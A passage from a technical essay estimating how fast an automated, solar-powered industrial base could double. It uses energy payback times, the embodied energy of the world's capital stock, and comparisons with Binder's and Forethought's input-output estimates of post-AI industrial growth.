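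Measuring the energy at the mine or well makes fossil fuels look better still. Raugei, in *Energy Return On Investment*, calls the resulting EROIs deceptively high. According to the IEA PVPS guidelines, the world average EROI of fossil fuels at the point of extraction fell from about 50 to 30 over twenty years, but the EROI of electricity from the same fuels stayed at around 3. *Net energy analysis must not compare apples and oranges* argues against using EROI to compare forms of energy that people cannot put to similar uses.

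Fossil fuels could still help an industry grow quickly at first, but not for long. The world's proven gas reserves would last about 50 years at the current rate of use, but only about five if gas use doubled every year.

### Storage, surplus capacity and power lines

A solar plant's energy payback time is calculated as if electricity were equally useful at noon and at midnight. A base that runs on solar power has to store some of its electricity, build more panels than it needs on an average day, or leave its machines idle.

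If the base needs one kilowatt day and night, and 60 percent of that passes through batteries, it must store 14.4 kWh a day. This takes 16 kWh of batteries if they use 90 percent of their capacity. The earlier estimate for lithium iron phosphate cells was 670 MJ of delivered energy per kilowatt-hour of capacity. If the casing, cooling and electronics of an installed battery raise this to 800 MJ, the batteries embody 13 GJ, or about five months of the base's output. They also lose around a tenth of the energy that passes through them, so the base needs about 7 percent more panels.

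Running through winter also takes more panels. In December, solar panels in central Europe produce less than a third of their annual average output, so a base there would need over three times as many to keep running normally. In a desert closer to the equator, 30 percent more might be enough.

The last addition is transmission. A high-voltage line that carries three gigawatts might contain 15 tonnes of aluminum and 45 tonnes of steel per kilometer, which together embody roughly 3,000 GJ. Over 1,000 km, this comes to 1 GJ per kilowatt, and the converter stations at each end might add another 0.5 GJ. If the line loses 5 percent of the power, making up for the loss takes about twice as much energy as building the line.

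| Part of the supply | Embodied energy per kilowatt of steady power (GJ) | Payback time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar plant in a sunny place | 38 | 14 |
| Batteries for one night | 13 | 5 |
| Extra panels for battery losses | 2.5 | 1 |
| Extra panels for winter | 12 | 5 |
| 1,000 km power line | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Extra equipment for line losses | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | about 70 | about 27 |

The total is almost twice the figure for the solar plant alone. The power line adds little because batteries at the solar plant even out the flow of power. If the line had to carry the midday peak, it would need at least four times the capacity.

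Long cloudy periods are much harder to cover. Batteries for three sunless days would embody 64 GJ, more than the original solar plant. Slowing the machines for a few days would usually take less energy than building that much storage.

Shutting down every night would be worse, because factories running only eight hours a day would need to be three times as many for the same output. Some equipment also can't stop for long. In an aluminum smelter, for example, the molten bath would freeze. Adding wind power to solar would reduce the need for both storage and extra panels, since wind turbines often produce power at night and in winter.

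The base in this example would need about 2.5 kWh of storage per rated kilowatt of panels, before adding panels for winter. Home systems use less. Krebs, Frischknecht and Stolz (2020), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Residential PV and Battery Storage Systems*, studied a 10-kilowatt rooftop system with batteries of 5 to 20 kWh, or 0.5 to 2 kWh per rated kilowatt. The battery accounted for 15 to 25 percent of the greenhouse gas emissions from the solar power that the household used.

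### The dispute over solar power with storage

A decade ago, estimates that included storage were far worse. *Energy intensities, EROIs (energy returned on invested), and energy payback times* (Weißbach, Ruprecht and colleagues, 2013) compared eight kinds of power plant without any credit for displaced fuel, and added pumped-water storage to wind and solar plants. Storage lowered the EROI of solar panels in Germany from 3.9 to 1.6 and that of wind power from 16 to 3.9. Gas and coal plants had EROIs of around 30, not counting the fuel itself, and nuclear plants had an EROI of 75. Weißbach and colleagues thought a modern economy needed an energy source with an EROI of about 7.

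If solar plants last 25 years, an EROI of 1.6 means a payback time of almost 16 years. By the growth formula, an industrial base powered by such plants that wore out at 4 percent a year could double only every 29 years, even if it reinvested all its energy and its other machinery took no energy to make.

Raugei published a critical comment, and *Rebuttal* (Raugei, Carbajales-Dale and colleagues, 2015) continued the argument. Raugei's later guidelines for IEA PVPS differ from Weißbach and colleagues' approach in three ways.

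EROI depends partly on the unit of energy. In the guidelines' example, a ground-mounted solar plant takes 3,130 MJ of primary energy per square meter and generates 26,400 MJ of electricity over 30 years. Its EROI is 8.5, or 28 if the electricity is counted as the primary energy that a 30 percent efficient grid would use to generate it. Raugei argues that the energy invested and the energy produced must be in the same unit, or an EROI above one no longer proves that the plant is a net source of energy. That is correct, but measuring both as delivered energy would also meet this requirement. If half the delivered energy invested in this plant was electricity, its EROI would be about 18.

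Another question is whether storage belongs in the calculation. Raugei points out that nuclear and coal plants, like solar plants, can't follow demand on their own, so a grid that relied on just one of them would also need storage or other plants. Because the amount of storage a grid needs depends on its whole mix of plants, Raugei recommends adding storage for the grid and not for each technology. This is a good reason not to rank solar panels against nuclear plants by their EROI with storage. But the calculation for a base that runs only on solar power must still include all the storage it needs, because its grid consists only of solar plants.

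Raugei also doubts that anyone can set a minimum EROI for a modern economy. Past estimates assumed that people would keep burning fuel in inefficient engines and boilers. Electric motors and heat pumps do the same work with less energy, so an economy that used them could run on a lower EROI.

For an automated base, the age and location of the panels matter more than the two sides' methods. Weißbach and colleagues calculate that storage multiplies the energy invested per unit of output by 2.4, while in the estimate above, batteries, extra panels and the power line multiply it by about 1.9. The solar plants themselves differ more. Without storage, their plant's EROI of 3.9 over 25 years means a payback time of 6.4 years, compared with 1.2 years for a new plant in a sunny place.

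## How much energy is embodied in the world's existing capital

*S*, the energy embodied in a whole industrial base, includes the energy embodied in mines, smelters, factories and machines as well as the power supply. Nobody has designed an automated base in enough detail to add these up one at a time, but the world's existing capital gives another way to estimate *S*. Today's economy can make every kind of machine and building it uses, so dividing the energy embodied in its capital by its yearly energy supply gives the whole-system payback time of a real industrial base.

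### What the world has built

The in-use stock is the mass of material in working buildings, infrastructure, vehicles and machines. It was about 792 billion tonnes in 2010, 23 times as much as in 1900. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) estimated that it reached about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020, give or take 6 percent, roughly the dry weight of all living things. The stock had been doubling about every 20 years, and the world was adding 30 billion tonnes a year.

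Concrete and the loose sand and gravel under roads and buildings make up about four-fifths of the mass of the world's existing capital. Steel makes up 3 percent, and aluminum and copper together make up little more than 0.1 percent.

In 2016, the world's roads contained about 313 billion tonnes of material, housing 290 billion, other buildings 234 billion, and other civil engineering, such as bridges and dams, 243 billion. All machinery, vehicles and short-lived products weighed only 13 billion tonnes, just over 1 percent of the total.

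### How researchers estimate the stock

Nobody can weigh the world's buildings, so most global totals come from production statistics. Researchers estimate how much of a material entered use each year, assume how long it lasts, and add up what should still be there. If *F*(*m*) is the amount that entered use in year *m*, and *s*(*a*) is the fraction still in use at age *a*, then

stock in year *n* = sum over all earlier years *m* of *F*(*m*) · *s*(*n* − *m*).

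The lifetimes are the weakest part of the estimate, because many buildings are still standing and nobody knows how long they will last. Growth in the use of a material reduces the error, because less of the stock is old. If use grows 3 percent a year, assuming a lifetime of 60 years instead of 40 raises the estimated stock by about 20 percent, compared with 50 percent if use is constant.

The alternative is to count things and multiply by the material in each. In *Global end-use inventory of the anthropogenic mass*, Matitia (2022) did this for 23 classes of items, including railways, roads, houses and ships. For railways, Matitia collected the length in 132 countries and assumed 117.7 tonnes of steel per kilometer of track. The total for all classes was about two-thirds of the mass that production statistics imply. Most of the missing mass was concrete, probably in industrial buildings and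 other structures that few people have surveyed. The aluminum estimate was almost 60 percent too high, perhaps because the figures for aluminum per square meter of floor came mostly from rich countries.

Global estimates of material stocks differ most for non-residential buildings, which matter most here because they include factories. *Quantifying material stocks in long-lived products* (Streeck, Baumgart and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 studies and found that estimates for the same use typically differ by a factor of about two, but those for non-residential buildings differ by a factor of seven.

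### Adding up the energy

A billion tonnes of material at 1 MJ/kg embodies one exajoule (EJ), which is a billion gigajoules. The table multiplies each material's 2020 stock by the delivered energy needed today to make finished products from raw materials. Matitia compiled the stocks, and the figure for bricks comes from Elhacham and colleagues.

| Material | Stock (billion tonnes) | Energy, with range (MJ/kg) | Embodied energy (EJ) |
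|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 549 | 0.8 (0.6–1.0) | 440 |
| Loose sand and gravel | 386 | 0.1 (0.05–0.2) | 40 |
| Bricks | 91 | 2.5 (2–3) | 230 |
| Asphalt | 65 | 2.5 (0.5–3) | 160 |
| Steel and iron | 35.4 | 40 (30–50) | 1,420 |
| Wood and paper | 16.4 | 5 (2–10) | 80 |
| Plastics | 3.6 | 90 (80–100) | 330 |
| Glass | 2.0 | 12 (10–15) | 25 |
| Aluminum | 1.0 | 120 (100–150) | 120 |
| Copper | 0.5 | 50 (40–70) | 25 |
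| Construction work | 1,150 (whole stock) | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | 230 |
| Total | 1,150 | – | about 3,100 |

The energy values for metals and plastics follow the earlier estimates. The 40 MJ/kg for steel is a compromise between about 30 for reinforcing bars and about 50 for machine parts. The other values are rougher, and the one for construction work, which covers moving earth and putting materials in place, is a guess. The value for asphalt is high for a material that is mostly gravel because it includes the heating value of bitumen, the oil product that binds the gravel. The low value for asphalt excludes this heating value.

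The total ranges from 2,200 EJ with every item at its low value to 4,100 EJ with every item at its high value. If the energy data omit a fifth of the supply chain, the central figure rises to about 3,900 EJ.

Steel makes up 3 percent of the mass of existing capital but almost half of its embodied energy, while concrete makes up nearly half of the mass and a seventh of the energy. Large errors in the mass of gravel or concrete therefore have little effect on the total energy, but a 20 percent error in the steel stock would change it by 9 percent.

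### Comparison with published totals

Published totals for the world's capital appear to measure carbon emissions rather than energy. *The legacy environmental footprints of manufactured capital* (Wang, Hertwich and colleagues, 2023) gives the closest estimate, using input-output tables to trace the emissions from making all capital built since 1970 and still in use in 2019. The total is 254 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about five years of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Buildings and other structures account for more than 80 percent of it.

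Converting this to energy first requires subtracting the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off when it becomes cement, whatever the fuel. For the concrete now in use, that was probably about 35 billion tonnes. The remaining 219 billion tonnes equal a little over six years of emissions from burning fuel, at about 35 billion tonnes a year. If making capital emits as much carbon dioxide per unit of energy as the rest of the economy does, it took six years' worth of the world's energy, or about 2,800 EJ.

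That is close to 3,100 EJ, though the conversion is crude. Steelworks and cement kilns burn a lot of coal, so each tonne of their emissions corresponds to less energy than average, which makes the estimate too high. But the carbon total leaves out everything built before 1970, which makes it too low.

### Energy spent then and energy needed now

The two totals also measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted the emissions released when each asset was built, while 3,100 EJ is the energy needed to build the same assets today. Neither total includes assets already demolished or scrapped.

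Old capital generally took more energy to make than its replacement would today. By worldsteel's figures, the steel in a bridge from 1965 took more than twice as much. But if a stock doubles every 20 years, at least half of it is no more than 20 years old. If the older half took 50 percent more energy per kilogram than it would today, and the newer half took no more, the energy actually spent would exceed the replacement energy by a quarter.

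Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Material and Carbon Footprints of Machinery Capital*, estimated that making the machines in use in 2000 took 3.3 billion tonnes of metal and emitted 26.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. For the machines in use in 2019, the figures were 7.3 and 52 billion tonnes. Emissions per kilogram of metal fell by only 12 percent between those years, partly because energy became cleaner.

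Using the world average energy per tonne of raw steel, which includes steel made from scrap, would lower the total by at least 200 EJ. Steelmakers made some of the existing stock from scrap, but little scrap would be available for a second copy of that stock.

For a growing base, replacement energy is the right measure, since it would build with today's methods.

### How long the world would take to rebuild everything

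Rebuilding the world's existing capital stock would take about 3,100 EJ. The world uses about 450 EJ of delivered energy a year, so if all of it went into rebuilding, the work would take about seven years, with a range of five to nine.

Industry uses about 170 of the 450 EJ, including the oil and gas that become plastics. This share agrees with an International Energy Agency figure, quoted by Matitia, of nearly 40 percent for the industries that process raw materials. With industrial energy alone, rebuilding would take about 18 years (range 13 to 24).

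These numbers fit the rate at which the world builds. The 30 billion tonnes added each year are 2.6 percent of the stock. If their mix of materials matches the stock's, they embody about 80 EJ, just under half of the energy industry uses in a year. The rest has to cover replacements as well as food, paper, fertilizer and packaging, which is plausible. A total of 10,000 EJ for the stock would be implausible, because the yearly additions alone would then take more energy than industry uses.

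The stock looks smaller when measured in money. Wang and colleagues value it at $543 trillion, or a little over four years of the world's economic output, while its embodied energy equals seven years of the world's energy use. Depreciation explains part of the gap. A truck may lose half its value in five years, but replacing it takes as much energy as before. Jiang and colleagues found that machines still in use in the United States, Japan and Germany had taken two to three times as much metal to make as their depreciated values would imply. Multiplying the book value of capital by an average energy per dollar could therefore greatly underestimate *S*.

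### What a self-copying base would have to copy

Most of the 3,100 EJ is embodied in things an automated industrial base could do without, such as houses, schools, shops and private cars. The base would need machinery, factories, mines, freight transport and power.

Jiang and colleagues count trucks, ships, computers and office furniture as machinery, but not goods that households buy. Converting the machinery's 52 billion tonnes of emissions to energy in the same way as before gives about 670 EJ. Multiplying its 7.3 billion tonnes of metal by 50 MJ/kg gives about 370 EJ, which leaves out the plastics and electronics. 500 EJ is a reasonable compromise.

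The base also excludes machines used in farming and in services, such as hospitals and offices. Measured by the emissions from making it, about 40 percent of the machinery the world makes each year goes to manufacturing and mining, 9 percent each to utilities and transport, and 6 percent to construction. If the existing stock is split the same way, these sectors hold 64 percent of it, or 320 EJ.

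There is little data on structures, so the next table allocates their energy by mass, at about 2.5 MJ/kg for buildings and civil engineering and 0.8 MJ/kg for roads. The base is assumed to need a quarter of the non-residential buildings, a quarter of the civil engineering and a tenth of the roads. The rest of the total is assigned to household goods.

| Part of the stock | World total (EJ) | Needed by the base (EJ) |
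|---|---|---|
| Machinery and commercial vehicles | 500 | 320 |
| Non-residential buildings | 600 | 150 |
| Civil engineering other than roads | 600 | 150 |
| Roads | 250 | 25 |
| Housing | 700 | 0 |
| Household goods, including cars | 450 | 0 |
| Total | 3,100 | about 650 |

On these assumptions, the base would need to copy only about a fifth of the world's capital. This would take 650 EJ, which the whole energy supply could provide in 1.4 years and industrial energy alone in 3.8 years. If the base needed half of the non-residential buildings and civil engineering instead of a quarter, the total would be 950 EJ, and the times would rise to 2.1 and 5.6 years.

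The longer time is the better guide, because *S* and *P* have to describe the same base. Today's factories and mines use 170 EJ a year, not 450. Industry would need more factories to use the energy that now heats homes and powers cars, and those factories would raise *S* as well. The 3.8 years is somewhat too long, though, because the 650 EJ includes trucks and construction machines whose fuel is not part of the 170 EJ.

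A base that ran on sunlight would also need a different power supply. Today's wells, power stations and grids embody little energy for what they deliver because most of them handle fuel. They account for perhaps 100 of the 650 EJ, and subtracting them leaves 550 EJ, or 3.2 years of industrial energy. Solar plants with batteries, spare panels and power lines add the 27 months estimated earlier, which brings the whole-system payback time to about 5.5 years.

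Idle equipment accounts for much of that. Many factories, like the Indiana vehicle plant, stand idle much of the time. If the machines and buildings outside the power supply did twice as much work, they would use roughly twice as much energy. Their share would then fall from 3.2 years to 1.6, and the total would fall to 3.9.

The base could also leave out factories for food, clothing and other consumer goods, many of which use little energy for their size. If leaving them out removed another third of the equipment but little of the energy use, the total would be about 3.3 years, more than two-thirds of it for the power supply.

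## The energy-limited doubling time with today's technology

With a whole-system payback time of 3.3 years, an industrial base that reinvested all its energy and never wore out could double in 2.3 years at best. The payback time comes from scaling down the world's existing capital. Breaking it down by component, per kilowatt of steady power, shows which components matter most.

### One kilowatt and the industry it runs

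The equipment that supplies a steady kilowatt of solar power embodies 70 GJ, including batteries for the night, spare panels for winter and a long power line. An automated base also needs machinery to use that power. The industries it would have to copy contain roughly 4 billion tonnes of machinery, not counting the energy industry. They use 170 EJ a year, an average of 5.4 billion kilowatts, so each kilowatt runs about 740 kg of machinery. If the machines did twice as much work and the base made no consumer goods, it would need only about 250 kg per kilowatt. At 70 MJ/kg, which allows for plastics and electronics, this machinery embodies 17.5 GJ. The same reasoning gives 8 tonnes of buildings, roads and other structures per kilowatt. These are mostly concrete and gravel, and embody 16 GJ at 2 MJ/kg.

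Robots would replace today's workers in an automated industrial base, but they would add little embodied energy. About 800 million people work in industry worldwide, or one for every 7 kilowatts. A robot working day and night might replace four of them, which means one robot for every 27 kilowatts. A robot and its share of a data center embody 10.7 GJ, or 0.4 GJ per kilowatt. Even one robot per worker would add only 1.6 GJ per kilowatt. The estimate includes 1 GJ per kilowatt for robots.

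The total is 104.5 GJ per kilowatt, or 3.3 years of output. If the base reinvests 90 percent of its energy and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, the growth formula gives

*g* = 0.9/3.31 − 0.05 = 0.22 per year,

which is a doubling time of 3.1 years. The table compares this central case with a faster and a slower one. The last column shows how the central result changes if only one input moves between its fast and slow values.

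| Input | Fast case | Central case | Slow case | Doubling time if only this input changes (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply (GJ per kW) | 45 | 70 | 95 | 2.3 to 4.1 |
| Machinery (kg per kW) | 170 | 250 | 370 | 2.9 to 3.4 |
| Energy to make machinery (MJ/kg) | 50 | 70 | 90 | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Structures (tonnes per kW) | 5 | 8 | 12 | 2.9 to 3.4 |
| Reinvested share | 100% | 90% | 70% | 2.8 to 4.3 |
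| Yearly wear | 3% | 5% | 7% | 2.9 to 3.4 |
| Doubling time (years) | 1.5 | 3.1 | 9.4 | – |

The fast case assumes that wind power and flexible working hours remove the need for most of the storage and spare panels, and that factories without people need a third less equipment and floor space. The slow case assumes that longer hours raise the machines' output by only a third, and that the data omit 26 percent of the energy embodied in the power supply, which brings the total for the supply to 95 GJ. Hagenaars and colleagues found a gap of 26 percent for solar emissions. Both cases set every input to an extreme value, so the true figure is probably well inside the range.

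The doubling time depends most on the power supply. The reinvested share matters almost as much, and its effect grows as it falls. At 50 percent, doubling takes 6.9 years, two and a half times as long as at 100 percent, because replacing worn equipment takes the same energy in both cases. The embodied energy of the machinery has a smaller effect. An error of 20 MJ/kg changes the doubling time by only two or three months, because the machines account for a sixth of the total.

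A different power source would therefore change the result more than better machines would. A nuclear plant embodies about 5 GJ per kilowatt, by the earlier rough calculation. If reactors took no time to build, the energy limit would allow a nuclear-powered base to double in about a year, with the other central values unchanged. Delays matter less for the solar base, where an average lag of six months would lengthen the central doubling time from 3.1 to 3.5 years.

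### The maximum balanced growth rate

Binder calculated a shorter doubling time from national accounts instead of masses and energies. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the full calculation, which uses 398-sector American input-output tables for 2017, along with data on the equipment and structures each industry owns.

The method is easiest to see in an economy with one product that serves as material, fuel and machine. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of the product as inputs and requires *b* dollars of capital, of which a fraction *d* wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything left over, it grows at

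*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − *d*.

This is the growth formula with dollars in place of energy. For *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.08, growth is 63 percent a year and the economy doubles in 1.1 years.

In an economy with many products, the growth rate also depends on the mix of industries. Extra steelworks are useless without machine shops to shape the steel and power to run those shops. The maximum balanced growth rate is the fastest rate at which all sectors can grow together when the economy reinvests everything, and it requires a particular mix of sectors. In Binder's results, construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. An economy with a different mix would first have to shift toward this one, which takes time.

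### Robots and computers in the tables

The 2017 tables describe an economy with human workers, so Binder added two sectors, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centers. Every industry buys computing to replace its workers, and robot bodies for physical work. Binder assumes that a $30,000 body replaces about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each, so an industry needs roughly 10 cents of robots for each dollar of yearly wages. A $425,000 server, including its share of the data center, replaces about 130 workers.

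No tables exist for a robot industry, so Binder approximated one with a mix of existing industries: 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. The server figure is much less certain because it depends on how much computing power is needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude.

At these costs, robots and data centers make up less than 2 percent of output and barely slow growth. If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Binder's later summary says that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers.

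### Growth with today's production methods

The next table shows how the growth rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* changes as Binder adds each complication. All the rates assume "emergency" utilization, meaning factories run around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Assumptions | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 |
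| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mines and wells need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Part of the output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 |

If every plant ran 168 hours a week, the growth rate with lags would be 0.95 a year and the economy would double in nine months. Binder expects an automated economy to double in nine months to 1.2 years.

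Other rich countries have rates similar to that of the United States. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 rich countries using coarser data and current working hours. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data look unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54.

The headline doubling time of 1.2 years is for an economy that still runs mostly on fossil fuels. Doubling the capital for mines and wells is meant to account for both poorer ores and the switch to renewable power, but it lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70 per year. When Binder modeled the switch directly, at 2023 costs and without lags, growth fell to 0.61 with solar power and to 0.37 with solar power and four hours of batteries. At 0.37, doubling takes 1.9 years, and that still doesn't include enough storage to last the night.

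Nuclear power gives 0.48 a year, much slower than the energy calculation above suggests. Reactors embody little energy for what they produce, but they are expensive, and the tables count all the equipment and specialized work behind that expense. Low embodied energy therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth.

### When energy is the bottleneck

Later in the series, Binder calculated a payback time for each sector, which is how long its capital must run to produce enough of the sector's own output to replace that capital. For steel, the calculation includes the steel in the steelworks, in the mines that supply them, and so on up the supply chain. If a sector has a payback time of half a year, the economy's growth rate cannot exceed 2 per year, however productive the other sectors are.

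This calculation also leaves out lags and capital that exists only for human workers, such as offices, so growth is faster than in the previous table.

| Sector | Payback with fossil energy (years) | Payback with solar electricity (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Electric power generation | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 0.05 |
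| Computing | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Growth rate of the whole economy (per year)** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

With fossil energy, no single sector accounts for the growth rate of 1.15 a year. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, but on its own it would allow a rate of 9 a year, about eight times as high. Growth is slower because every sector also needs capital made by the others. Making all energy free would raise the rate only to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half.

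With solar electricity, the power sector alone limits growth to 0.64 a year. The rest of the economy lowers the limit to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of 17 months. The reciprocal of the growth rate plays roughly the same role as the whole-system payback time. It is 2.1 years here, compared with 0.7 years when energy is free and growth is 1.5 a year. If free energy would allow the same growth in the electrified economy, the energy supply accounts for about two-thirds of the 2.1 years. Its share is the same in the worked estimate, 70 of 104.5 GJ, although the two methods share almost no data.

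The totals are also fairly close when the assumptions match. With full reinvestment and no batteries, spare panels or power line, the central case of the worked estimate gives a doubling time of 1.8 years, compared with Binder's 1.4.

Binder's two solar results are harder to reconcile. The later calculation leaves out offices and similar capital, so it should give faster growth than the earlier one, but it gives 0.48 rather than 0.61. The result evidently depends on how the switch to electricity is modeled. In the earlier calculation, one unit of electricity replaces three units of fossil energy. That ratio is reasonable for an electric truck but too high for a furnace, where a megajoule of electricity provides little more heat than a megajoule of gas.

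Binder also says that energy payback times are around a year for all of today's energy sources. That is roughly true of solar power, but the payback times in the fossil column are 41 days for oil and gas extraction and 30 days for electricity. The fossil figures are lower partly because a sector's payback time counts only its own product. The 30 days include the electricity used to make a power plant but not the coal burned to make its steel. In the solar economy, nearly all energy is electricity, so the figure of 1.57 years covers almost all the energy used. Even with the coal counted, fossil plants would have payback times well under a year. Kessides and Wade's payback times for them, which include all the energy used in construction, are between 0.09 and 0.15 years.

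Energy is therefore the main limit on an industry that builds its own solar supply with today's technology, but only one of several limits on one that burns fossil fuels. However, Binder estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

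### Choosing methods for cheap labor

Today's factories use methods that save labor because labor is expensive. In another part of the series, Binder asked how fast the economy could grow if it chose its methods again after robots had made labor cheap, using only technology that exists or once existed. Besides removing offices and services for workers, this economy would bring average plants closer to the best ones, replace durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and use more labor in place of machinery. Binder calculated that, with short lags, these changes together would raise growth to between 1.3 and 1.4 a year.

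Older production methods can also raise the growth rate. On the American tables, the maximum growth rate with free labor has more than halved since 1947, because industry has steadily replaced workers with machines. An old steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment may suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five workers and far more machinery. Binder let a computer choose the best method for each of 97 products from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Combining this with most of the other changes gives a growth rate of 1.7 to 1.8 a year. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling in four to eight months.

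Today's solar panels could not support growth that fast. With a payback time of 1.2 years, they need at least ten months to double even if nothing else requires energy, and with Binder's figure of 1.57 years they need at least 13. The range of four to eight months therefore assumes fossil fuels or some better power supply. Older methods may also use more energy, as steelmaking did in the 1960s. The extra energy matters a lot if it comes from solar panels, but little if it takes little capital to produce.

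### Prices, averages and book values

Input-output tables capture far more of the supply chain than the worked estimate, which relies on rough masses and a few assumptions about how intensively machines could run. But the tables are in dollars at 2017 prices, and batteries and solar panels have become much cheaper since then. With projected costs for 2035, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates growth with solar power and four-hour batteries at 0.49 a year instead of 0.37.

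The 398 sectors also overstate the detail in the analysis. The data on industries' capital cover only about 70 broad groups, so all the industries in a group get the same capital per dollar of output. A specialized industry that needs unusually expensive equipment could be a bottleneck without showing up in the results.

The way the accounts value capital is a more serious problem, because it probably makes growth look too fast. Binder uses the depreciated value of each industry's equipment and buildings, which is less than the cost of rebuilding them. Jiang and colleagues found that this gap was a factor of two to three for machines. If it were as large for all capital, the true growth rate would be less than half of Binder's. The error is probably smaller, since some old equipment does produce less, and some loses value only because better models exist.

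Holding production methods fixed makes growth look too slow, because other methods give faster rates. Assuming full reinvestment makes it look too fast. Binder's summary gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, about twice the time without consumption. "Half its output" seems to mean half of what remains after replacing worn equipment. Growth would be slower if that half also had to cover replacements. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

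### Estimates from factories and wages

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for Forethought is simpler. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the appendix prints billions by mistake), so they would take about two years to add value equal to their capital. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the doubling time. They think that running factories day and night would outweigh the cost of robots and of faster construction, and that AI management could make factories two to four times as productive. This lowers their estimate to about a year or less.

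Treating the two years as a doubling time ignores compounding. If factories reinvested their output continuously and nothing wore out, their capital would double in 1.4 years, before any of these adjustments. But the calculation is also too optimistic in leaving out the mines and power plants that supply the factories, which need more capital per dollar of output than the factories do.

Their other estimate compares a robot's cost with the wages it would replace. A robot that works three times as many hours as a person, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this to between one and two years, because a growing industry has to build new factories quickly instead of spreading the cost of old ones over many years. They then lower it to about a year, assuming AI would eliminate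 the cost of human planning and design. They are right to give this method less weight, because wages measure what people now pay for work, not how much machinery that work can produce, and wages would fall as robots became common.

Neither estimate includes an energy budget. Both count energy only through its price, which spreads the cost of a power plant over decades of output. An industry that doubled every year could not spread the cost that way, so the price understates how much energy would constrain it. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 9.6 GJ (about 2,700 kilowatt-hours) embodied in a humanoid robot would cost $270, less than 0.3 percent of the price of a $100,000 robot.

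Binder's and Forethought's estimates of about a year are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it may seem. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, and both calculations divide the output of American industry by the value of its capital, using figures from the same government agency.

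## How far redesigned power systems could lower the floor

In the central estimate for today's technology, the power supply accounts for two-thirds of the energy embodied in the industrial base. The reader who raised the payback objection under Forethought's 2025 essay called the energy payback time of solar panels (one to four years in a meta-analysis) a hard limit on the doubling time. The reader expected storage and the factory's own embodied energy to lengthen the doubling time further.

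Another reader replied that this limit holds only for current panels. No physical law makes a panel take a year to generate the energy used to make it, and duckweed, a small floating plant that also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two. The first reader mostly agreed, but pointed out that panels can't become much more efficient, so making the payback time much shorter requires using less energy to make them. At some point, that would leave them too fragile to survive a windstorm.

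Duckweed shows that something solar-powered can copy itself in days, with measured doubling times of about 1.3 to 4.5 days. But copying itself is much easier for duckweed than for a factory. The plant takes carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, so it never has to crush rock or smelt metal, and it doesn't supply electricity to anything else.

In 2026, Binder addressed the question more directly by designing a complete solar power system that uses as little material as possible and lasts only one year.

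### A solar film built to last one year

Binder's panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples, much as farmers cover soil with plastic sheeting. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square meter. Its two light-absorbing layers, one for visible light and one for near-infrared, are made of perovskites, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometer thick captures about 99 percent of the light it can use.

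These two layers weigh less than 5 grams per square meter and embody 0.3 MJ. The plastic sheets around them embody 1.9 MJ, and thin coatings of aluminum oxide that keep out moisture embody 1.2 MJ. With electrical contacts, staples and the energy for laminating the film, the total is 4.1 MJ per square meter. At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square meter over day and night. Binder assumes that the film converts 25 percent of it and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. The film would then generate as much energy as it embodies in 28 hours.

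Copper cables collect the current from each hectare of film, and a converter in the middle raises the voltage for transmission. The cables and converter add 1.9 MJ per square meter. With panels included, the system weighs 143 grams and embodies 6 MJ per square meter. Today's large solar plants embody about 1,100 MJ per square meter and use more than 17 kg of glass, aluminum and steel. Nearly all of the saving comes from using less material, because Binder assumes that most materials take about as much energy per kilogram to produce as they do now.

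### Storage and a long power line

For storage, Binder chose iron-air batteries, which charge by turning iron oxide into metallic iron and discharge by letting the iron react with air. Their main ingredient is iron ore, which takes very little energy to mine. The batteries embody 3.8 MJ for each megajoule they can deliver, and more than a third of that is energy from the first charge that they never return. By the earlier estimate, lithium iron phosphate cells embody about 190 MJ for each megajoule of capacity. But iron-air batteries return only about 55 percent of the energy put into them, so the system needs more panels.

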